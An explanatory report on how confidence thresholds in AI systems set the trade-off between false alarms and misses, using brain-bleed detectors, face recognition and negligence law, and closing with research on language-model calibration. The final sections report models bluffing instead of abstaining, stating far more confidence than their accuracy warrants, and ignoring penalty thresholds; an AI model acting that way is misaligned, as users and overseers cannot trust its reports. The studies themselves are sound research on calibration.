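# AI confidence thresholds and the allocation of blame

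## What a confidence threshold is and who sets it

A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which an AI system acts. For each case, such as a brain scan or a face on a shop camera, the system computes a confidence score, which expresses how strongly it favours an answer like "this scan shows a bleed". If the score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alert or reports a match. Otherwise, it does nothing. Somebody chose the threshold, and since no threshold sorts every case correctly, that choice largely determines how many false alarms and misses the system will produce.

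Radiologists also have a rough cut-off for when a grey patch is worth reporting, but nobody can look it up afterwards. A software threshold is stored in a settings file and often in a log, sometimes with a date and a name. Anyone deciding who is responsible for an injury can therefore use an unusual kind of evidence, a written record of a choice made in advance about how often the system would be wrong.

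### From score to action

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a free machine-learning library, splits the work into a prediction and a decision. Estimating the chance of rain is a prediction; taking an umbrella is a decision. By default the library predicts "positive" whenever the estimated probability exceeds 0.5, a rule its authors call "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". A doctor looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than overlook a cancer, so a sensible cut-off for that job lies well below 0.5. In an insurance example in the same guide, tuning moved the cut-off to about 0.02. The model and its scores stayed the same, and only the actions changed.

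A score of 0.8 means "80% likely" only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 turn out positive. Many products are not well calibrated. In April 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a tool that moves scans with suspected bleeds up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer's summary, published by the FDA (2023), lists the cut-offs at which the company tested it. For one type of bleed on thin-slice scans, a cut-off of 0.014 gave a sensitivity (the share of bleeds caught) of 98.0% and a specificity (the share of negative scans left alone) of 89.4%. At 0.083 the sensitivity fell to 89.8% and there were no false alarms. Every test scan that scored 0.083 or more therefore had a bleed, although a calibrated score of 0.09 would mean a chance of about one in eleven. The test set had a high proportion of bleeds, which exaggerates the gap between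 the scores and the actual rate. Still, a juror who found "0.09" in a log might well conclude that the software had considered a bleed very unlikely.

Scores also do not carry over from one product to another. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, cites a South African comparison of 12 commercial products. At a threshold score of 0.5, the share of cases caught ranged from less than half to 89.1%, depending on the product.

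### Ten thousand scans

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 head scans, 100 show a brain bleed. At threshold A, the lower of two settings, the AI tool catches 95 of the bleeds and raises 990 false alarms. At threshold B, it catches 80 and raises 198. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are false alarms, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that are missed bleeds.

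| | Threshold A (lower) | Threshold B (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds caught | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Scans flagged | 1,085 | 278 |
| Scans not flagged | 8,915 | 9,722 |
| False discovery rate | 990 ÷ 1,085 = 91.2% | 198 ÷ 278 = 71.2% |
| False omission rate | 5 ÷ 8,915 = 0.06% | 20 ÷ 9,722 = 0.21% |

Moving from A to B avoids 792 false alarms but misses 15 more bleeds. This trade-off exists because some faint bleeds score lower than some harmless things that resemble blood. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) found that calcium deposits and blur from patient movement typically set off false alarms in the bleed detector it tested. A better model can reduce the overlap in scores, but moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

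The same errors can sound mild or alarming depending on the denominator. Under B, 99.8% of scans without an alert are free of bleeding, but the software misses one bleed in five. Both figures reflect the same 20 patients whose bleeds were missed. In a lawsuit, the defense would probably cite the first figure and the plaintiff the second.

The accuracy figures in the example are realistic. Commercial products in the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* had a pooled sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 95%. One of them, Viz.ai ICH, had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% in *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, close to the figures for threshold B. Yet only 19% of its alerts were false, against 71% under B, mostly because about 9% of the scans in that study showed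 a bleed, against 1% in the example. If 1,000 of the example's 10,000 scans showed a bleed, the share of B's alerts that would be false would drop to 18%. A developer can therefore publish honest figures for sensitivity and specificity without knowing what share of alerts will be false at a particular hospital, which the hospital is better placed to find out.

The example omits what happens after the software fails to flag a bleed. With the tool that the FDA cleared in 2023, clinicians still read every scan, and an alert only changes the order in which they read them. A miss by the software therefore delays the diagnosis, and the bleed goes undiagnosed only if the clinician misses it too.

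### Two thresholds with a person in between

Many systems use two cut-offs, so that the machine decides the clear cases and a person decides the rest. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a version in which customers of the image-recognition service can send any prediction below a chosen confidence level to human reviewers. Tombach and colleagues tried a similar approach with software that reported its confidence in either answer, bleed or no bleed, on a scale from 50% to 100%. They counted every scan below 60% as positive so that a radiologist would look at it.

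When A and B are used together, the software raises an alert on the 278 scans that reach B and clears the 8,915 that fall below A, so nobody looks at the five of those that contain a bleed. The remaining 807 scans go to a radiologist, and 15 of them, about one in 54, contain a bleed.

Whoever sets the two numbers also decides how much tedious reading the radiologist must do and how many chances she has to miss something. If she overlooks three of the 15, the record will list three human errors. In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider argues that a person placed in the decision can shield the company that designed the system from liability, and that such a person cannot make up for poor design choices upstream. Her argument concerns incentives and doctrine. How juries and courts treat the radiologist is a separate, empirical question.

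### Who controls the number

The developer builds the system and sets its original or default threshold. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a police force, and the user is the person who acts on the output. Other writers use these terms more loosely. In the trade press, an "end user" is often a whole police department, which counts as a deployer in this report.

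Sometimes the developer fixes the threshold and the deployer cannot change it. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common in X-ray software. At the vendor's default threshold, the tool it tested caught 46.8% of the outpatients with fluid around the lungs. A threshold fitted to the hospital's own outpatients caught 87.2%, but specificity fell from 98.0% to 69.3%. For lung nodules in inpatients, the default was too low, and a higher threshold reduced false alarms without losing any sensitivity. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* tested two products at factory settings because the scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A hospital that cannot adjust the threshold can buy the product or decline it, but has little other say over the errors.

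Other developers ship a default that the deployer may change. Amazon's face-matching service is the best-known example. In a post that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the company gave its default as 80% and recommended 99% where accurate matches matter. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls the number of misidentifications "a direct result of the threshold setting" and leaves that setting to the customer. A commentator in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) likewise said that choosing an appropriate threshold is "always incumbent on any end user". But it is hardest to say who set the threshold when the default is adjustable, because a deployer that never opens the settings page keeps the developer's number,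 perhaps without knowing that there is one.

Finally, a developer can supply only the scores and leave the deployer to write the rule. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for Gemini's filters, describes all of these arrangements in a single product. Filters for child sexual abuse material are fixed, while those for hate speech and other harms have adjustable levels. A restricted setting turns off automatic blocking and returns the scores so that customers can apply their own rules. The adjustable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list further down the same page still labels "medium and above" as the default. A company that defended itself by citing the default would therefore have to show which one it meant.

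The FDA (2026) file on a stroke-detection tool lists ten tested operating points, with sensitivities from 78.1% to 89.2%. The manufacturer mentions a typical but non-binding bar of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for such devices. In the scan example, A clears that bar and B just reaches it, so the bar would not settle the choice between 5 misses and 20. Not every hospital is free to choose its own threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

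### What a log can hold

A full log entry would contain the score, the threshold in force and the software version, along with who last changed the threshold, when, and for what stated reason. Suppose a patient's bleed went unflagged at a hospital running threshold B. If the log records only "no alert", investigators cannot tell whether the patient was one of the 15 whom A would have caught or one of the five whom both settings miss. The choice of threshold made the difference for the 15, but the model itself failed the other five. This distinction matters in a negligence case because the plaintiff normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. With the score and threshold, investigators can tell which group the patient was in, and with the name, date and reason, they can trace who changed the threshold, if anyone did.

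The version matters because an update can shift the whole scale of scores, so a threshold that stays constant in the log can have a very different effect. Chen and colleagues describe a new release of one tuberculosis product that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. Equipment has a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, one threshold flagged 5.0% of cases on Philips machines and 23.5% on Siemens machines.

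The reason for choosing a threshold is easy to write down. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* specified thresholds before testing an eye-screening tool, aiming for 99% sensitivity on the ground that people generally regard a miss as worse than a false alarm in screening. That one-sentence reason shows that someone considered both errors and which one they preferred to avoid. In its 2026 letter, the FDA also reminds the stroke tool's manufacturer of its duty to document design changes and approvals, but that duty covers the manufacturer's own changes, not a hospital's adjustments.

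In practice, records often contain less. Google Cloud's sample output for a blocked reply includes a score of 0.954 for dangerous content, the label "high" and a flag for the block. It omits the threshold, so the entry would look the same whether the customer had set the filter to block at low, medium or high. That setting is in the customer's request, so only a customer who keeps both the request and the output can reconstruct the decision. When the filter is off, Google returns none of this data. For another version of the service, Google's *Safety settings* shows an error with a code and a short message, but no score.

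Even a perfect log does not record whether each case was truly positive. Chen and colleagues cite a screening project in the Philippines where raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 appeared to increase the share of missed cases from 4.4% to 10.0%. Those figures are estimates, since most people below the threshold never had a laboratory test. Follow-up tends to reveal false alarms, but a missed case can go unnoticed until the patient falls ill.

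### The legal terms

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, calls it "undue carelessness" and applies it both to developers who design or test a system carelessly and to those who use the finished system carelessly. A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, present in every unit, that makes the product unacceptably unsafe. A default threshold shipped in every copy seems much more likely to qualify than a setting that one hospital changed. Choi adds that American courts now decide most product cases by asking what was reasonable, so negligence and design defect claims are more similar than their definitions suggest. Punitive damages are money that a court awards to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the injury.

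Choi points out that the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST leaves threshold values to "human judgment", so a court deciding whether a threshold was reasonable has no official figure to compare with the one in the log. A written reason for choosing B might then be the best evidence that the hospital took care, or that it knew about the 15 extra misses and went ahead. Does an explicit, logged threshold shift blame, and if so, to the developer who set it, the deployer who kept or changed it, or the user who relied on it?

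## What a threshold says about the cost of each kind of error

Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold, based on the relative harm of a false alarm and a miss. Anyone who finds a threshold in a log can run the formula backwards to work out how the person who set it must have weighed the two errors. If a hospital's system missed a bleed, a plaintiff could present the result to a jury as the hospital's own judgment of how bad such a miss is. The arithmetic is sound, but the inference holds only under conditions that many real systems do not meet.

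### The formula

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient without being sure. Call the probability of disease p. A doctor who treats makes a mistake if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − p. A doctor who holds back makes a mistake if the patient is ill, which has probability p. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Treating is therefore the better choice when

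pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold t equals F/(F + M), where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss, so F/M equals t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, 0.9 that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.05 that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the example of a cancer that would do four times as much harm if missed as an unnecessary invasive procedure would, which gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. The threshold depends only on the ratio, so it would be 0.2 whether both harms were minor or severe.

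M measures how much worse off an ill patient is when the doctor misses the disease than when the doctor catches it. For a bleed that no surgeon could treat, M is small even if the bleed is severe. A high threshold for a deadly condition is therefore weak evidence of callousness until we know how much an alert would have helped.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of ordering a test first, which requires two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests in between. An AI system that sends its middling scores to a human reviewer has the same structure. In the simplest case, each review costs R and the reviewer never errs. Review then costs less than clearing the case automatically when R < pM, or p > R/M, and less than acting automatically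 when R < (1 − p)F, or p < 1 − R/F. The lower cut-off, R/M, depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a miss, but not on F, the cost of a false alarm. Someone who applied the one-threshold formula to a lower cut-off of 0.02 would conclude that a miss was 49 times as bad as a false alarm, when R/M = 0.02 means that a miss costs as much as 50 reviews.

### Fifty-three false alarms per miss

In the scan example, moving from threshold A to threshold B avoids 792 false alarms but adds 15 misses, or 52.8 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. A does less total harm if a miss is more than 52.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and B does if it is less.

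The probability formula gives the same answer. Of the 807 scans that score between the two thresholds, 15 (1.9%) contain a bleed. F/(F + M) is also 1.9% when M is 52.8F. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether a 1.9% chance of a bleed justifies an alert.

A hospital's choice of B therefore reveals, at most, that it considered a miss less than 53 times as bad as a false alarm, which could mean 50 times or 2. If a false alarm costs $20 of a radiologist's time, a plaintiff could say that the hospital valued a prompt diagnosis at less than $1,056. The defense would reply that the $20 leaves out the harm to other patients, who wait longer whenever a healthy patient's scan jumps the queue, perhaps including a patient whose bleed the software missed. Both sides would be arguing about F, which the log does not record.

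Medical researchers compare settings like these with decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recounts. The method scores a test by its net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* writes as

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t),

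where n is the number of patients and t is the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would act. The last factor converts false alarms into the currency of cases caught. For a doctor who would act on a 1% chance of a bleed, it is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one bleed caught. Threshold A then has a net benefit of 95/10,000 − (990/10,000 × 1/99) = 0.0085, and B has 80/10,000 − (198/10,000 × 1/99) = 0.0078. The difference is worth seven extra bleeds caught per 10,000 scans with no extra false alarms. Flagging every scan would score exactly zero for this doctor, as would flagging none. For a doctor who would act only above 1.9%, B comes out ahead.

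*Decision curve analysis* explains that, in standard use, t both sorts patients into positive and negative and sets the weight on false positives. This assumes that the cut-off matches the doctor's values. The calculation above separates the two functions by taking the software's settings as given and finding which of them suits a doctor with known values. A court could do the same to check a threshold against a hospital's stated priorities. Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of values of t, so they need not settle on one person's view of the harms.

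### The Hand formula is also a threshold

American negligence law has a formula with the same structure. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's deckhand and a harbormaster had readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, which soon broke loose. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the bargee who looked after it had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

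Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless in leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if B was less than P times L. (Hand's B is unrelated to threshold B.) Hand gave no figures for P, L or B. He reasoned from the crowded harbor, the wartime bustle and the short January days, and held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. As a result, the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

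Dividing B < PL by L gives P > B/L, so the formula requires a precaution once the probability of harm passes a threshold of B/L. This looks different from F/(F + M) because the person who takes a precaution bears its burden in every case, including those where it prevents a loss. Suppose a check costs $100 and always prevents a $10,000 loss. A needless check wastes $100, so F is $100. Skipping a needed check costs $10,000 but saves $100, so M is $9,900. F/(F + M) is then 100/10,000, or 1%, which is also B/L.

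Hand's reasoning applies to the choice of a setting as well as to a single patient. If the precaution is running A instead of B, its burden is the cost of 792 more false alarms, and the expected loss it prevents is the cost of 15 misses. The hospital should have run A if 792F is less than 15M. This means a miss must cost more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as before.

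Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, doubts that the formula works for AI, although courts often rely on it elsewhere. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors cannot, asking a doctor to verify its output imposes a burden that "effectively approaches infinity". The burden of debugging a network with billions of parameters is almost as hard to estimate, and the probability of harm is uncertain because companies can keep records of failures internal. Htin fears that courts will instead infer carelessness in hindsight from the accident itself.

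Those objections are much weaker against a threshold. A hospital can change the setting without understanding the network, and with a good set of test scans it can count the extra false alarms and the avoided misses before anyone is hurt. The harm from each error remains hard to measure. Still, a court could fill in much of Hand's formula with numbers that existed before the accident, which is possible for few other precautions in AI. Whether this helps or hurts a hospital depends on whether its choice of threshold passes Hand's test.

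### When the inference fails

Investigators can read a value judgement directly from a threshold only if the score is calibrated. For example, the bleed detector that the FDA cleared in 2023 has a threshold of 0.083, which, taken at face value, treats a miss as 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Yet choosing 0.083 over the alternative of 0.014 meant missing more bleeds to avoid false alarms, which is hard to guess from such a low number. Investigators can instead count how many cases near the threshold turned out positive, provided that somebody kept the test data.

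Even a well-calibrated score loses its meaning when the base rate, the share of cases that are positive, changes after deployment. Suppose a hospital considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With bleeds in 1% of its scans, it rightly chooses B. The share then rises to 10% when the hospital becomes a regional trauma center. If the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, moving from A to B now avoids 720 false alarms per 10,000 scans but adds 150 misses, or fewer than five false alarms avoided per added miss, so the hospital should switch to A. If nobody revisits the setting, someone reading the log could infer that the hospital considers a missed bleed less than five times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital never believed that, and its fault, if any, was failing to check the setting.

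The distortion also runs in the other direction, and Bayes' rule gives its size. At a base rate of 10%, a calibrated score of 0.5 means that scans with that score are nine times as common among bleeds as among harmless scans. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a scan with the same score shows a bleed are 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.5 for the first population intends an alert to mean that a bleed is at least as likely as not. In the second population, the software will raise alerts when the chance of a bleed is only about 8%.

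Face recognition software often reports only how alike two images are. The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many faces are in the database and whether the person on camera is among them. If a threshold lets through one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, a shop with a watchlist of 100 people would wrongly flag about one visitor in 1,000, and a police force searching a million photographs would get about ten false matches per search. Amazon's advice to use a 99% similarity threshold where accurate matches matter therefore does not mean that the company considers a false match 99 times as bad as a missed one.

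Staffing can also determine the threshold. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer A, but A produces 1,085 alerts per 10,000 scans. If its radiologists can handle only 300, it has to use B, and an outsider would wrongly infer that it considers a miss less than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever set the staffing budget made the value judgement, perhaps without ever hearing of the threshold.

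A default reveals even less about the deployer. A hospital that never opened the settings page did not weigh one kind of error against the other, and the developer may not have either, since 0.5 is a convention in software libraries. It is fairer to infer a judgment from the default if the hospital saw the error rates at several settings and kept it. Even a deliberate choice can leave the ratio unknown. The researchers who aimed for 99% sensitivity in their eye-screening tool explained why, but did not say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

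The formula also doesn't show who bears the costs. A company might count a false alarm as an irritated customer and a miss as a lawsuit it will probably win, and the threshold that minimizes its own costs could be far from the one that minimizes the total cost to everyone. Hand's formula, by contrast, includes injuries to others. When a threshold does reveal the values of whoever set it, a plaintiff would want to know whether F and M were the harms to patients or only the costs to the company.

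### Confidence targets for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar choice whenever they can either answer a question or admit that they do not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff partly because most tests reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

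This scoring makes it worthwhile to answer only above t. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats "I don't know" when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule again, with F = t/(1 − t) and M = 1, the point a model forgoes by staying silent when it knows the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all the scores by 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The expected score for answering is then p − t.

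Kalai and colleagues do not present the threshold t as a measure of real harm. They call it impractical to tailor the penalty to each application and group of users, and say that grading would be objective even if the thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary or even random". A benchmark's confidence target is thus explicit and recorded, but readers cannot infer its author's values from it. A company that copied 0.75 from a benchmark into a medical chatbot would have a record of the threshold but no reason for choosing that value.

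### How far models' stated confidence can be trusted

The rule works only if the model has a good estimate of p, which is usually obtained by asking the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap varied with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, they were underconfident. A single threshold for all questions would therefore be too lax on hard questions and too strict on easy ones. Models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated on the lifespan task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

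Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than guessing at 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's more recent models, came last at 0.367.

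A good result on one test does not carry over to the next. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported confidence averaged 97.8 out of 100, and 84.3% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's reported confidence averaged 89.3, and 97.1% of its answers were right. A deployer that replaced one model with the other would need to reset its threshold, as it would after a software update.

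The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. The scores still helped to rank the problems. It solved four of the 17 that it rated at 0.75 or higher, and five of the other 70. Using 0.75 as a cut-off would therefore have been a good way to allocate a computing budget, but anyone who took the scores literally would have expected about 13 or more solutions from the 17. A threshold on such a score can be useful in practice and still mislead a court about how much risk the person who set it accepted.

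Part of the problem may be how models turn internal signals into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it tested, but in a direction of their internal activity almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. The study reduced calibration error by steering stated confidence towards the internal estimate of accuracy. A developer who logs only stated confidence may therefore be recording the worse of two available estimates.

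Good estimates are also of little use if the model ignores the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told several frontier models how many points they would lose for an error, and the models almost never declined to answer, even under extreme penalties. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a partial response in Gemma 27B, a mid-sized Google model, which abstained more often when its confidence was low. However, a rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold it was given.

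Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models to separate the effect of the stated threshold from that of the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were small, and Moon notes that four frontier models in a later study by Kalai's team did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored better by never answering. A prompt that reads "answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore poor evidence of what the system did, even though it is good evidence of what the deployer wanted.

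Enforcing the threshold in separate software gives the deployer more control. Moon asked the models whether their answers were true, used questions with known answers to convert the replies into calibrated probabilities, and released only the answers that scored above the threshold. The share of answers released fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the system answered 29% of the questions at 0.75 and did worse than if it had answered none.

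## Moral and economic arguments about who answers for the errors

Someone has to choose the weight that the threshold formula gives to each kind of error. Philosophers of science argued about who that should be long before anyone sold software that scores brain scans, and their arguments apply closely to developers and deployers.

### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

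Richard Jeffrey replied, in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. His example, which Karaca (2021) recounts in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child has more to lose from an error than a vet about to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe would impose one standard of proof on both. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report a probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the harms.

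A developer who provides scores and lets the deployer choose the threshold can offer the same defense. An emergency department and an outpatient clinic may reasonably want different thresholds on the same bleed detector, and the developer has never seen the patients at either one. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper on models that pick from a fixed set of answers and attach a probability, advises deployers to "treat the confidence threshold as a policy choice" and to re-measure calibration on their own traffic. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) argues that medical AI should report more than its most likely label, and proposes measuring how often the full probabilities would lead to a different decision. A developer whose product reports only "bleed" or "no bleed" has set the threshold itself, a choice Jeffrey wanted to leave to others.

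Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. In software, the equivalent hypothesis is that the scores are calibrated, and deployers who trust it can be badly mistaken. In two studies cited in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), thresholds chosen without a statistical safety margin exceeded the permitted error rate in about half of the settings in one study and in 49% to 73% of trials in the other.

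Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that because scientists' statements carry authority, scientists can foresee that people will act on them and that errors will do damage. She added that scientists also risk error at earlier stages that decision-makers never see. In her example, a study of rats exposed to the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths on slides of rat liver counted as cancer. A pathologist who leaned towards "cancer" made dioxin look more dangerous, and a regulator who received only the totals could not correct for it. The same problem can affect bleed detectors. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans tended to call faint patches harmless, the detector will give low scores to later patients with similar patches, and the hospital will have no way to see why.

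Karaca finds another value judgment in the training. Developers can instruct a learning algorithm to treat one error as worse than the other, but the data cannot determine how much worse. For a bank's credit model, that depends on how the bank weighs risk-taking against financial security. This weighting can also change what the scores mean. If training gives each bleed ten times the weight of a harmless scan, a scan with a 1% chance of a bleed will tend to score about 9%, because the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99. A hospital that applied the threshold formula to that score would count the harm of a miss twice. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) makes the more general objection that an individual's "true" risk depends on modelling choices about which other people count as similar to her, and that calling the result a probability hides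 those choices.

Part of Jeffrey's position still holds. Karaca accepts that once somebody has chosen the test data and the measure, comparing predictions with the correct answers involves no social values, so a developer can report a sensitivity of 95% neutrally. But whether 95% is high enough depends on trade-offs, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, maintain that no formal method can resolve these. Even neutral findings have consequences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition to predict people's life outcomes, where wrongly concluding that these outcomes are highly predictable could lead governments to misallocate public money.

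The recipient must also be able to use the number. Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, considers software that looks for hidden signs of awareness in brain-injured patients who do not respond to spoken commands. Its false discovery rate is high, but Birch argues that telling families the rate alone could confuse, alarm and mislead them. They need a clearly explained probability for their own relative. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives a hospital the error rates at several thresholds, for patients like its own, has a good claim to have handed over the decision, and a much better one than a developer who supplies raw scores and a slider.

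### Control, knowledge and a real alternative

Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, about the risk. Many also require that the person had a real alternative. How far each party meets these conditions depends on who can set the threshold.

| Threshold | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the developer | Chooses it; knows the test results but perhaps not the local error rates | Can only buy the product or decline it | Can question an alert but not change the setting |
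| Default that the deployer can change | Chooses the starting point and can foresee that many deployers will keep it | Can change it, but may not know that it exists | Can question an alert and perhaps ask for a change |
| Set by the deployer | Controls the scores and the information that comes with them | Chooses it and can measure local errors | Can question an alert and perhaps ask for a change |

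Default thresholds are the hardest case because the developer knew about the setting and the deployer had the last chance to change it. A developer who shipped 0.5 out of habit has little justification, since *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes that cut-off as a convention without a clear principle behind it. Ignorance excuses the deployer only if the deployer had no good reason to check the threshold. A hospital that runs the software on thousands of patients should have asked about it. A corner shop that rents a camera has a better excuse, especially if the supplier never mentioned the setting.

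A fixed threshold does not always excuse the deployer either. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people who act for their own reasons can be responsible for what they do even if, unknown to them, they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a hospital studied a product locked at threshold B, the higher setting in the scan example, and bought it because B produced so few alerts. The lock would hardly excuse the hospital for the 15 extra misses.

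The user's position depends more on the type of error. A false alarm gives her something to check, as when a security guard compares the face on the camera with the watchlist photograph before stopping a customer. A miss produces no alert, so the guard cannot correct it. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway may still catch a bleed the software missed, but not if the software removes the scan from her list.

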